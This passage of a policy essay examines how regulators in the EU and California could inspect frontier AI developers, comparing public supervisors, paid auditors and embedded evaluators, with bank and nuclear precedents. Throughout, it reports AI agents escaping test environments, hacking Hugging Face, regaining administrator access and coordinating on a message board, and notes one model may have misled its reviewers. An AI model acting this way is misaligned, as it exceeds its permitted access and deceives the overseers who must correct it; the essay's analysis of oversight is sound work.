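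They describe this as a serious limitation. The model made errors that they did not catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. It was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. A regulator could use another company's model, but unless the regulator ran that model on its own machines, it would be giving one developer's secrets to a rival.

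OpenAI had considerable control over what the reviewers could cover and publish. It set the dates, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all of the data came from July 7 or later. It could remove any non-public information from the published report, but the reviewers could say whether anything important was missing. They say that, apart from the cuts they marked, OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. One marked cut concerned how the main model had been trained and used, which may partly explain its behaviour. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, but the reviewers' terms did not let them pursue this.

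The reviewers could not settle some questions in six days. They don't know what the agents did, if anything, with the administrator access to Artifactory that they regained on July 13. Other questions were off limits from the start, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the agents had penetrated its systems, how good its own investigation was and whether the attack was part of a wider pattern. The on-call staff's decision on June 27 fell within the agreed dates, but none of the seven agreed questions covered it. A regulator would probably have asked about it first. The question about a wider pattern also mattered, because California later said that OpenAI had admitted to more than 80 losses of control.

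### Who has a right to look

OpenAI invited the reviewers and could have refused them. Until August 2026 the European Commission also depended largely on developers' consent to examine their models. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reports that in May OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had not produced an agreement on access.

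The European Commission's *Article 91* page describes the AI Office's power to demand documents from the provider of any general-purpose model, including any additional information it needs to assess whether the provider is complying with the Act. The Office no longer has to wait for providers to volunteer this information. It must state its purpose and a deadline, but it doesn't have to suspect a violation. Its demands could cover alert logs and test records as well as formal documentation.

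The AI Office's power to evaluate a model is stronger and has more conditions. Under the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office may then evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level. An alert from the scientific panel can prompt such an investigation but isn't required.

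The European Commission can demand much more access than OpenAI gave the three reviewers. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lists model weights, source code, the infrastructure that runs the model and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can specify how fast the connection must be, which would have mattered to reviewers who needed OpenAI to raise its usage limits. It can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do, so that the company can't learn which tests they ran and prepare for them next time.

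The EU AI Act is weaker on interviews and visits. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes that the Act, unlike the EU's Digital Services Act, did not generally let the Commission conduct interviews, take statements or carry out inspections. The AI Omnibus has since partly changed this. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office can now make on-site inspections. A draft that national governments discussed would have let the office's officials see the "premises, documents, employees and data" of AI companies, according to Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act*.

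This new power appears to apply to the AI systems that the office supervises, such as a chatbot made by the company that trained the underlying model, and not to the models themselves. It might still extend to systems used only inside a laboratory, since Kwon and Casper read the Act as covering a system that a company puts into service for its own use, unless its sole purpose is scientific research. If they are right, inspectors could perhaps visit a developer to examine the agent that writes its code, but might have no right to examine an experimental model there.

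California has no comparable powers. SB 53 entitles the state to summaries of a developer's risk assessments but not to the data behind them. American drug companies must give the Food and Drug Administration detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing. The attorney general can issue subpoenas, but he served one on OpenAI only after the Hugging Face attack became public. A proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let officials request code, data and model weights. Kwon and Casper object that officials would need to know which company to ask, and that the bill could be enforced only after a system had been released outside the company.

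### Have the European powers been used?

As far as is publicly known, the Commission has used only its power to request information. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported on August 26 that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies, its first regulatory move under the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. One asked developers about security, independent testing and how they monitor models after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the AI Office.

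The safety requests resemble a routine inspection because they concerned general duties rather than a single event. But the Commission sent them only weeks after the summer's hacking disclosures, so it is hard to say whether it would have sent them even without those disclosures.

The later questions were part of an investigation. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in October about the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU. On November 6 it sent both companies more questions, including how many incidents there had been. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, explained that the companies' incident reports had not given the Commission an overall picture and that it had learned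 of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

A regulator that relies on written questions can miss an escape that the company never noticed, even if the company answers every question honestly. Only someone who examines the systems directly has a chance of finding it.

Bloomberg's sources expect formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, which suggests that it has not yet evaluated a model from either company. The Act exempts research, but the sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that legal experts have questioned whether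 the Act reaches that far. If it doesn't, the AI Office may be able to demand the weights of a model on sale but have no right to examine the tests from which both companies' agents escaped.

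## Who should inspect a handful of powerful developers, and how closely?

A legal right to see a developer's test records is of little use unless the people who read them understand them and are independent enough to displease the company. The three reviewers who investigated the Hugging Face attack understood what they read, but they worked at OpenAI's invitation and on terms it had agreed to. A government could send its own officials, license private auditors, or require developers to give outside evaluators a permanent place inside the company. When there are only a few developers, all of these options cost less, but keeping the inspectors independent is harder.

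### What close attention would cost

If regulators staffed the American frontier developers as the Federal Reserve staffs large banks, with 15 to 20 people each, they would need 45 to 120 supervisors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses much smaller teams, normally keeping at least two resident inspectors at each of the country's 54 nuclear power plants, or at least 108 in total. At two per company, six AI developers would need 12.

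The bank figure is probably the better guide. Nuclear inspectors check plants that change slowly, using agreed measures of risk such as the estimated frequency of reactor core damage. Specialists from regional offices support them. A frontier developer changes its systems constantly, and there is no agreed way to measure their safety.

Two people also couldn't keep watch at all hours, and much of the Hugging Face attack happened on a weekend. After holidays and illness, one full-time employee covers about 35 of the 168 hours in a week, so it takes five people to keep one on duty at all times. A team of 15 would have ten left to read logs, interview staff and repeat tests.

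Suppose each supervisor cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, far more than most officials. A staff of 120 would then cost $60 million a year, or $10 million for each of six developers. That $10 million is 2% of revenue for a company that only just counts as "large" under the state laws, and a much smaller share for the biggest. The $60 million is six times the $10 million that ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* mentions for CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models. Financial regulators commonly cover such costs by charging fees to the firms they supervise.

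Computing could cost more than the staff. The reviewers at OpenAI used about $400,000 of computing in six days, and *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI supplied the credits free. At that rate, analysing one developer's records for a year would cost about $24 million, and analysing six developers' records about $146 million. Supervisors wouldn't need to work at that intensity all year, but they would need their own computing budget so that the company under inspection couldn't decide how much they read.

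### What small numbers take away

The study of random safety inspections in California compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 others. Suppose an AI regulator closely supervised three of only six developers, chosen at random, and all three then had fewer serious incidents than any of the others. That would be the strongest possible evidence from such a trial that supervision works, but it would happen by chance one time in 20 even if supervision had no effect, because there are 20 ways to choose three developers from six. A regulator is therefore unlikely ever to have good statistical evidence that its supervision of AI developers works.

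A supervisor can ask every company the same question at once. Bank supervisors call this a horizontal examination, and they relied on it more after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics complained that studying banks one by one had hidden risks the banks shared. A supervisor who learned that OpenAI's agents had escaped through a software service could have asked the other developers about their own test environments the same day.

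Supervisors would also depend on the companies for expertise. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman point out that government has little access to the technical knowledge needed to turn a public demand, such as making AI safe, into workable requirements. Much of that knowledge belongs to the developers. If a few companies employ most of the people qualified to inspect them, many candidate inspectors will have worked for one of those companies or will hope to.

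Each company also has political weight. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Anthropic's expected stock market listing could value it at more than $2 trillion, so an official who halted its work could alarm many investors. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped them to address opponents' concerns.

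Developers can also help write the rules. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, complained that the federal bill it circulated in Congress would make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block a dangerous model. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied by listing decisions that he said showed the company's good faith, including its support for SB 53. Mowshowitz also notes, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Amodei opposed broad federal override of state law in a November essay. Amodei's support for regulation may be sincere, but a company that helps draft the law still has influence over who inspects it.

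### Public supervisors

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills proposes that the law should forbid companies to train models using more than a certain amount of computation unless they submit to supervision. Officials would receive regular reports, ask for more when something worried them, and sit in on internal meetings. At first they might do little more than pass good safety practices from one developer to another. If they found a serious risk, they could delay a release, require changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke the company's licence.

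Wills thinks this suits a young technology because officials can learn about it before they commit to detailed rules. He concedes that companies may not know in advance what will satisfy a supervisor, and that an overzealous one could hold up useful products.

One condition for using supervision in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* is that it can achieve its aim. An agency with no engineers would fail this condition however dangerous the models were. Wills would attract engineers with the chance to do public service and real decision-making power, since governments are often unwilling to match industry salaries. He would also limit the agency to the most capable developers and the most serious risks, so that other duties don't distract it.

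Advocates of dedicated continuous supervision would assign a permanent team to each developer. They argue that safety can deteriorate between scheduled visits, and that the worst dangers may arise while a company is using a new model internally, long before release. The team would combine constant light monitoring, such as automatic feeds from the developer's alert systems, with occasional deep examinations of a single subject. It would mostly judge how well the company manages risk. Bank supervisors ask managers how they became comfortable with a decision, and an AI supervisor could have asked OpenAI the same question about the June 27 alert.

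This kind of supervision is rare because it is expensive. It makes sense where accidents do great damage, firms are complicated and few in number, and conditions change fast. Frontier AI meets these conditions now, but the number of firms could grow as today's capabilities become cheaper to reproduce. The team needn't sit in the company's offices, since most of the evidence is digital, and British bank supervisors already work mostly outside the banks' offices.

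Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants outside evaluators, not government officials, to monitor developers continuously. He argues that the US government lacks the talent, and that any expertise it built up might end up in the wrong place, because several departments are competing for control of AI policy and some will lose. He also argues that engineers would stop talking in a chat channel if security officials joined it, and he dislikes placing government staff inside private companies, which he compares to Chinese practice. His point about talent is persuasive today but could weaken if governments began to hire experts. He accepts that the government would need some capacity of its own to oversee the evaluators.

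### Auditors paid by the developer

Illinois's yearly audits will be compulsory for large developers from 2028, but the developer hires and pays the auditor.

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, takes almost the opposite approach. The state will approve auditors, but developers don't have to hire one. According to the text of the law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until January 2028 to set the criteria for these "independent verification organizations". The agency must also have procedures for suspending them over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or lapses in cybersecurity. Developers may pay them market rates, but the payment can't depend on the audit's result. If somebody sues over harm from the model, the audit is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

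Other governments are considering similar schemes. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* reports that Connecticut has created a pilot with up to five verification organisations. The federal FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require the largest developers to retain one. Under these schemes, developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers.

Banning payment by result doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because an auditor can guess that a harsh report may lose it next year's contract. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, measured the effect of this conflict in Gujarat, among plants that had to hire a private environmental auditor. The auditors reported that 7% of the plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, and many of their readings fell just below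 it. When independent engineers measured the same plants again, 59% exceeded the limit.

The economists then randomly selected about half of 473 plants. For these plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had engineers re-measure a sample of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. The plants responded by cutting pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it can't show precisely how much each contributed.

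Rif Saurous of METR, who evaluates AI developers, described the same pressure at a California Senate hearing, saying that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the work continues, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The pressure is greater when an auditor has few clients. An auditor with 20 equal clients loses 5% of its income if one leaves, but an auditor whose only clients are two of the five frontier developers, each paying the same, would lose half.

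The remedies from Gujarat would also be harder to apply. Random assignment requires more than one competent auditor, but Leicht considers METR the closest thing to a full-service investigator, with Apollo Research approaching it and a few others covering narrower subjects. If only two organisations could do a job and one had recently advised the developer, the job would have to go to the other.

Officials could copy the re-measurement by repeating a random fifth of an auditor's tests. They would have a 20% chance of catching an auditor who had falsified one result, and a 67% chance of catching one who had falsified five. But an auditor can please a client without falsifying anything, by accepting a weak test or reading an ambiguous safety framework the way the company does. Repeating the tests would then give the same results.

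Hadfield and Freedman defend licensed private oversight by arguing that the government would keep the essential powers. It would decide which outcomes matter, such as limits on a model's help with biological weapons, and license several organisations to verify each outcome. These organisations would design and run the tests, and the government could revoke a licence if one lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. Developers would want verification because it would help them in court and might lower their insurance premiums. Hadfield and Freedman point to FINRA, a private body that regulates American brokerage firms under the SEC's supervision.

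Freedman runs Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this model and backed SB 813, so he is not a neutral judge of it. But he and Hadfield are right that public officials will struggle to keep up alone. Their model's weakness is its reliance on revocation. Gujarat's auditors already needed state certification, and it didn't keep them honest because officials rarely had a second measurement to show that a report was false. FINRA is an awkward precedent because brokerage firms pay for it but can't readily switch to a more lenient rival. Competition between verifiers could raise standards if officials chose among them, but developers could lower standards by choosing lenient ones.

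AI Frontiers recommends mandatory liability insurance instead, because an insurer would lose its own money if it misjudged the risk. This should work for moderate harms, but in a catastrophe the insurer's loss is capped at the policy limit. If a policy covered $1 billion and a disaster cost $100 billion, the insurer would bear 1% of the damage and have little reason to worry about the rest. Hadfield and Freedman add that insurers can't price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable.

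### Evaluators inside the company

In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory third-party tests covering cyber abilities, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and for a government agency that could block dangerous models. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before they fly.

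In September, Anthropic's CEO proposed that each developer give a team of outside evaluators continuing access like that of employees, which developers could start doing without a law. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its stated practices, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished model (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*). Anthropic said it would do this whatever its rivals did, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

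Embedded evaluators could avoid several problems that the reviewers of the Hugging Face attack faced. They would have more than six days, could look for records themselves, and might hear about something like the agents' message board in ordinary conversation. Leicht imagines a few of them reading the company's chat channels and logs and eating in its cafeteria. They would also see decisions about how to set up a training run, which may matter more than any test of the finished product.

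As long as outside evaluation is voluntary, a developer can end it or limit what the evaluators publish. METR spent months inside Anthropic investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing at about twice their earlier rate. Some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk were redacted from the published version. Those findings may have contained real secrets, but readers can't judge whether the redactions were justified.

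### What California has proposed

On September 18, Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend how the law could require outside evaluators at AI companies and independent verification of their safety frameworks. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* reports that in 2024 he vetoed a bill that would have required third-party audits.

*AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, the agencies' report from mid-November, centrally recommends that the state set minimum standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). Licensed verifiers would turn the standards into tests and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Hadfield was one of the report's four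 expert advisers, and the report closely follows the model she defends.

The report also suggests that the state consider having officials assign evaluations to auditors, as one element of the Gujarat reform did, so that developers would no longer choose their own. CalMatters also lists a surcharge on auditors' fees, but the money would go to CalCompute, a planned public computing service, and AI companies would still pay the fees. CalMatters lists no recommendation that officials repeat a sample of the auditors' tests. Doing so would be cheap and would give the power to revoke licences some force.

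The recommendations are not law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to act quickly on incident reporting and emergency shutdowns.

| Model | Who picks the inspector | Can the developer drop the inspector? | What the state sees | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public supervision | The agency | No | Whatever it demands | Proposed |
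| Illinois audits | The developer | Yes, by hiring another | The report, with the company's redactions | Required from 2028 |
| California's SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | Yes | The auditor's methods and funding changes, once a year | Criteria due by January 2028 |
| California's November recommendations | Possibly state officials | Not if officials assign auditors | Unredacted findings | Not yet law |
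| Embedded evaluators | The developer | Yes, while access is voluntary | What the evaluators report | Promised by Anthropic and OpenAI |

Europe already has some independent expertise to draw on. Stan reports that the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June, and its scientific panel can alert the AI Office to dangerous models. Panel members don't depend on developers for business, but as advisers they can't replace a team that follows one company every day.

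### Keeping inspectors independent

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees, which can happen without anyone intending it. The New Indian Express cites the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit, which is one reason to be wary when developers ask for inspectors.

One reason officials may go easy on a developer is the prospect of a job there. If an official earns $200,000 and a developer might pay her $1 million, she has a reason not to make enemies there, even if nobody mentions the job. Agencies can impose a cooling-off period, during which former supervisors may not work for the companies they supervised. This should work especially well in AI because technical knowledge ages so fast that an engineer would be worth much less to a developer after two years away. But it could also deter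 good engineers from joining the agency. Higher agency pay would make a developer's offer less tempting and help the agency recruit.

A shared outlook is harder to prevent. Supervisors who spend every day with a company's staff may start to accept the staff's view of what is normal. Leicht values evaluators' rapport with the laboratories because it gives evaluators better information, but admits it also makes them less likely to challenge the laboratories. He expects evaluators to become tougher once the law guarantees their access.

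Bank regulators typically rotate supervisors at least every five years to reduce the risk that they grow too close to the banks they oversee. AI supervisors might need to rotate more often, because they could quickly grow close to a small group of researchers. But rotation loses knowledge. If a supervisor needs six months to understand a developer, she spends a quarter of a two-year posting learning, compared with a tenth of a five-year posting. Regulators could rotate part of the team each year so that someone always remembers the company's history.

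A second regulator can also notice when the first has become too lenient. The same few developers operate in California, New York, Illinois and Europe, so each government could review another's findings with little extra work. A developer would then have to win over several agencies to escape scrutiny. However, the reviews would work only if the agencies could legally share their findings.

Central funding is the most direct way to protect private auditors from pressure by the developers they inspect. A developer could pay a public fund what it would otherwise pay its auditor, and officials could then choose and pay the auditor. The developer would pay the same amount but could no longer reward or punish the auditor.

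Publication rights matter because secrecy makes capture harder to detect. Auditors should send their full reports directly to the regulator. The public version could leave out secrets, but the auditor should be free to say what kind of information is missing and whether it would change a reader's conclusions. OpenAI's reviewers had roughly this freedom under their agreement, and a law could make it standard.

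### Secrets and security

Inspectors would see information that rivals and foreign governments want to steal. Wills warns that this access could make supervisors targets for hackers, and an agency that kept copies of several developers' files would be a more attractive target than any one of the companies.

The risk of spying through inspectors depends on what they can see. If 50 people at a developer could reach the weights of its best model, giving 20 supervisors the same access would raise the number of people a spy could bribe or trick by 40%, compared with 4% for two supervisors. Most inspection work needs alert logs, test results, permissions and interviews. Supervisors seldom need the details of a training method, which may be the developer's most valuable secret. Those who need the weights can work on the developer's own machines and take nothing away.

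Trade secrets also become a problem when the same supervisors visit rival developers. A supervisor who has seen one company's solution to a safety problem may be tempted to suggest it to another. Wills counts passing on good safety practice among the advantages of supervision, but it could make developers less willing to show their best work. The agency could ask permission before sharing a technique, or describe the result it wants without revealing how a rival achieved it.

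If supervisors leave files on the developer's machines for security, they depend on the developer to preserve those files. The law would therefore need to set a minimum period for keeping logs and test records, long enough to cover the time between an incident and the first questions about it. In the case of the message board at OpenAI, four months passed between the first stray file and the company's full report.

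## How should the channels be combined, and what happens after a warning?

Complaints, whistleblowers, incident reports and inspections each miss some problems, so a regulator should use all of them. Together they still catch less than one might expect, because incident reports and whistleblowers both depend on somebody inside the company noticing the problem.

### Channels that fail together

Let q be the chance that someone at a developer notices a given safety problem, and say it is 0.4. Once somebody has noticed, the company reports the problem with a chance of 0.5 and an insider discloses it with a chance of 0.3. Officials hear nothing if both stay silent, so their chance of learning about the problem is

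0.4 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.26

These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones for any developer. Whatever the numbers, the total can't exceed q. In this example, officials would hear about only 40% of problems even if the company reported everything its staff noticed. Bigger fines for failing to report and stronger protection for whistleblowers would bring the total closer to 40% but not past it.

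When one channel produces no warning, the other is also less likely to produce one. Before hearing anything, an official would put the chance of an insider tip at 0.12. If the company files no report, that chance falls to 0.075, because the missing report makes it more likely that nobody noticed a problem.

Adding an inspector who has a 0.3 chance of finding the problem, whether or not staff have noticed it, raises the total to 1 − 0.74 × 0.7, or about 0.48. This is a larger gain than perfect reporting would have brought. But if she reviews only incidents that staff have already written up, and picks out 30% of the unreported ones, the total reaches only about 0.30. An auditor who sees only what its client chooses to show is limited in the same way. To reach 0.48, an inspector has to look at raw logs, repeat tests or stage a breach.

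Better monitoring inside the company could help even more than an inspector. If q doubled to 0.8, the company and its staff would together reveal 52% of problems, provided the company didn't become more reluctant to report as it found more. Outsiders' complaints don't depend on q. Hugging Face, for example, noticed an attack that OpenAI had missed.

### Which channel should lead

The earlier two-by-two table sorted harms by how visible they are and how many people they affect. It suggests the following pairings for three problems that a regulator of frontier developers is likely to face.

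| Problem | Lead channel | Main check on it | What silence from the lead channel could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury to many users | Complaints | Inspectors' samples of the developer's conversation logs | Users don't realise that a model harmed them |
| Attack on one outside company | The victim's complaint | The developer's incident reports | The victim hasn't noticed, or prefers to keep quiet |
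| Safety failure that managers conceal | Routine inspection | Whistleblowers | Inspectors are reading the wrong records |

When a chatbot injures many users, somebody will almost certainly complain, so officials will learn that the problem exists, but not how common it is. A complaint about a chatbot's replies to a suicidal teenager should therefore lead officials to ask the developer for a random sample of similar conversations, with the names removed. If 12 of 1,000 contained a dangerous reply, and users had 100,000 such conversations a month, roughly 1,200 conversations a month would contain one.

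An attack on one outside company leaves evidence both at that company and at the AI developer. In July, Hugging Face had traces of a break-in but had not identified the culprit. OpenAI had known since July 5 that something had taken control of one of its internal services, but neither company had to report what it knew to California.

The state's November recommendations would give developers 48 hours instead of 15 days to report a critical safety incident, according to CalMatters. Developers would also have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, according to Rob Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, strongly supports the plan.

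Under such a rule, California might have received OpenAI's report on July 7. When Hugging Face went public about the attack nine days later, an official could have asked OpenAI that afternoon whether its agents were responsible. OpenAI worked this out on July 20, so asking would have brought the answer at most four days sooner, and the attack was already over. The report itself could have mattered more, because OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, and an official who had just read about the compromised service might have asked it to wait. This assumes that OpenAI would have recognised the compromise as a loss of control.

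When a company conceals a failure, somebody inside knows about it by definition, so q is 1, but the company will not report it. If an insider has a 0.3 chance of speaking up, adding an inspector with the same chance of finding the problem raises the total chance of detection from 0.30 to 0.51. If managers alter the records and the inspector's chance falls to 0.1, the total is 0.37. Inspection should still be the main channel, because officials can decide when and how often to inspect but can't arrange for an insider to call. However, an insider may be the only person who can tell them that the records are false.

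### Visits that follow tips and visits that don't

Tips should decide where most inspectors go, since a tip can take them straight to the right log. But a regulator that followed only tips would spend its time inspecting developers that monitor their models well and whose staff feel free to talk. It would seldom inspect a developer with poor monitoring, because that developer would produce few reports and few tips.

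Suppose a regulator makes 20 visits a year to five developers. If it chooses 15 based on its concerns and draws a company at random for each of the other five, a developer that never attracts attention has a 67% chance of at least one visit. The regulator can do better by giving each developer one of those five visits and choosing the subject of each at random. Subjects might include test environments, contractors' accounts, old models still running on internal servers, and alerts that staff closed within a minute.

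Random draws will usually miss any particular problem. If the list has 40 subjects and inspectors take four at each annual visit, a given subject has a 10% chance of coming up in a year and a 41% chance of coming up at least once in five years. Random draws are useful mainly because they let officials measure how much the other channels miss.

For example, a developer might report 30 escapes from test environments in a year. Inspectors working from random samples of its network records find 20, six of which the developer had reported. The developer therefore reported 30% of the escapes that inspectors found, which suggests that there were about 100 in all. Ecologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate will probably be too low, because the escapes that are easiest for inspectors to find are also the easiest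 for staff to notice.

Officials can also compare channels without any arithmetic. If a victim complains of an attack and the developer responsible has filed nothing, either its monitoring failed or it decided not to report. If an engineer describes an incident that isn't on file, officials have found a possible breach of the law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California protects employees who report that their company has failed to file, which gives developers a reason to tell staff what they have filed. Staff can then check those reports against what they saw.

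Random visits also help to disguise tips. If half the visits are random, the company can't infer much from one.

### Five years of warnings at Wells Fargo

Detecting a problem doesn't help if nobody acts on it. If officials acted on only half of what reached them, the 0.48 from all three channels would fall to 0.24, less than the 0.26 they could achieve without any inspector by acting on everything.

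The best-documented example is the American bank Wells Fargo, where employees trying to meet sales targets opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. Its federal supervisor was the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which assigns teams of examiners to the largest banks. The OCC reviewed its own work in *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), and the Treasury Department's inspector general reached similar conclusions in an independent audit, *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities to Analyze and Address Inappropriate Sales* (2020).

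Wells Fargo ran an ethics hotline for its staff. By early 2010, OCC examiners were receiving the same reports as the bank's board, and sales violations were the most common complaint. On January 13, 2010, examiners asked Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the retail bank, about 700 whistleblower complaints that staff were gaming their bonus schemes. She said the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which it then investigated. The OCC reviewers found no evidence that the examiners asked for an analysis or looked for the cause.

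Tolstedt's answer was plausible, because a bank with a good hotline will receive more complaints than one with a bad hotline, just as a developer that watches its agents closely will record more escapes. The examiners could have tested her answer by investigating some of the complaints themselves. They did review 14 hotline cases that July, but the cases covered every type of complaint, and the examiners were judging how well the bank ran the hotline, which they rated satisfactory.

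The OCC repeatedly scaled back later plans for closer review. In 2011 it intended to spend 66 days examining how the bank paid ordinary staff, but it cut this to a 20-day review of the work of the bank's own auditors. Examiners reviewed the bonus scheme in 2013 only at a "high level", partly because they were short of people, and put off detailed testing until 2015. In a letter to the bank dated January 7, 2014, they said they had found nothing in the scheme that would encourage aggressive selling. By then, the Los Angeles Times had reported that employees were forging customers' signatures.

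That month, the bank told examiners that it had dismissed 30 people. The examiners considered this immaterial in a workforce of about 200,000. According to the OCC's 2020 charges against former executives, the retail bank had been dismissing 1,000 to 2,000 people a year for sales misconduct. The OCC did not examine the bank's oversight of sales practices until February 2015, five years after the meeting with Tolstedt. It fined Wells Fargo $35 million in September 2016.

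The examiners gave the Treasury OIG several reasons for the delay. They had ranked sales practices as low risk because deposit accounts don't make banks fail. The 2008 financial crisis had left them with more urgent work. They set their plans 6 to 18 months ahead and needed senior approval to change them. The bank also had a solid reputation, and its executives' explanations had sounded "reasonable and unrehearsed". The OCC's own handbook told examiners to do some periodic testing even in areas they considered low risk. An AI regulator should make random visits for much the same reason.

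The OCC also lost track of warnings. Between 2012 and 2016, its large-bank supervisors received 14 whistleblower cases about sales practices at Wells Fargo, and the reviewers found no documentation for eight of them. Staff kept such cases in three separate systems. In March 2010, the OCC ordered the bank to build a company-wide system for handling complaints. It closed that demand in October 2013, before the bank had fully complied, and moved the remaining work into a broader demand. The bank had still not fixed the problem when the reviewers reported in 2017.

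Better follow-up might not have uncovered everything. Wells Fargo later admitted that some of its leaders had played down the problem to examiners in 2015. But an examiner who traced 50 complaints to the accounts involved would not have depended on what executives told her.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Davis-Besse

Supervisors of Silicon Valley Bank identified the danger but were slow to make the bank deal with it. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and its depositors were mostly technology businesses that could withdraw large sums at once. In April 2023, the Federal Reserve published a review, led by its vice chair Michael Barr, of how it had supervised the bank. According to the review, examiners saw weaknesses in the bank's management of interest rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding on it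 until November 2022.

The bank failed in March 2023 after depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day. It had 31 supervisory findings outstanding, about three times as many as comparable banks. Fed staff had spent more than seven months preparing an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its risk management, but they had not delivered it. The bank had tripled in size in two years, which moved it to a different supervisory team. Staff told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion.

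An AI developer can change at least as quickly. A supervisor who spent seven months drafting an agreement about one model might finish it after the company had replaced that model with a more capable one.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had inspectors based at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, but still missed a serious danger. In March 2002, workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole about the size of a football into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to contain the high-pressure cooling water. Rust particles had been clogging air filters in the building around the reactor, so staff had to change them far more often than usual. Inspectors knew about the filters but did not connect them with the lid. That September, an NRC task force reported that the agency had failed to put together information it already had and had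 not followed up on similar corrosion at other plants.

NRC staff had also come close to shutting the plant down. After other reactors developed cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid, the staff wanted the plants most at risk to stop and inspect by the end of 2001. They drafted an order for Davis-Besse, but its owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the agency let the plant run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had done so largely to spare the company the cost of an early shutdown.

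Reviews like these start from a known disaster and leave out warnings that officials handled quickly or that turned out to be nothing, so they can't show how often regulators mishandle warnings. They are better evidence of where the response to a warning can fail. At Wells Fargo, nobody tested a comforting explanation. At Silicon Valley Bank, the supervisors understood much of the problem but took too long to act. At Davis-Besse, the people who wanted to act gave way because of the cost. OpenAI's on-call staff made a broadly similar decision, more quickly, when they let a hacking test continue after the June 27 alert.

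### Is California ready to act on a warning?

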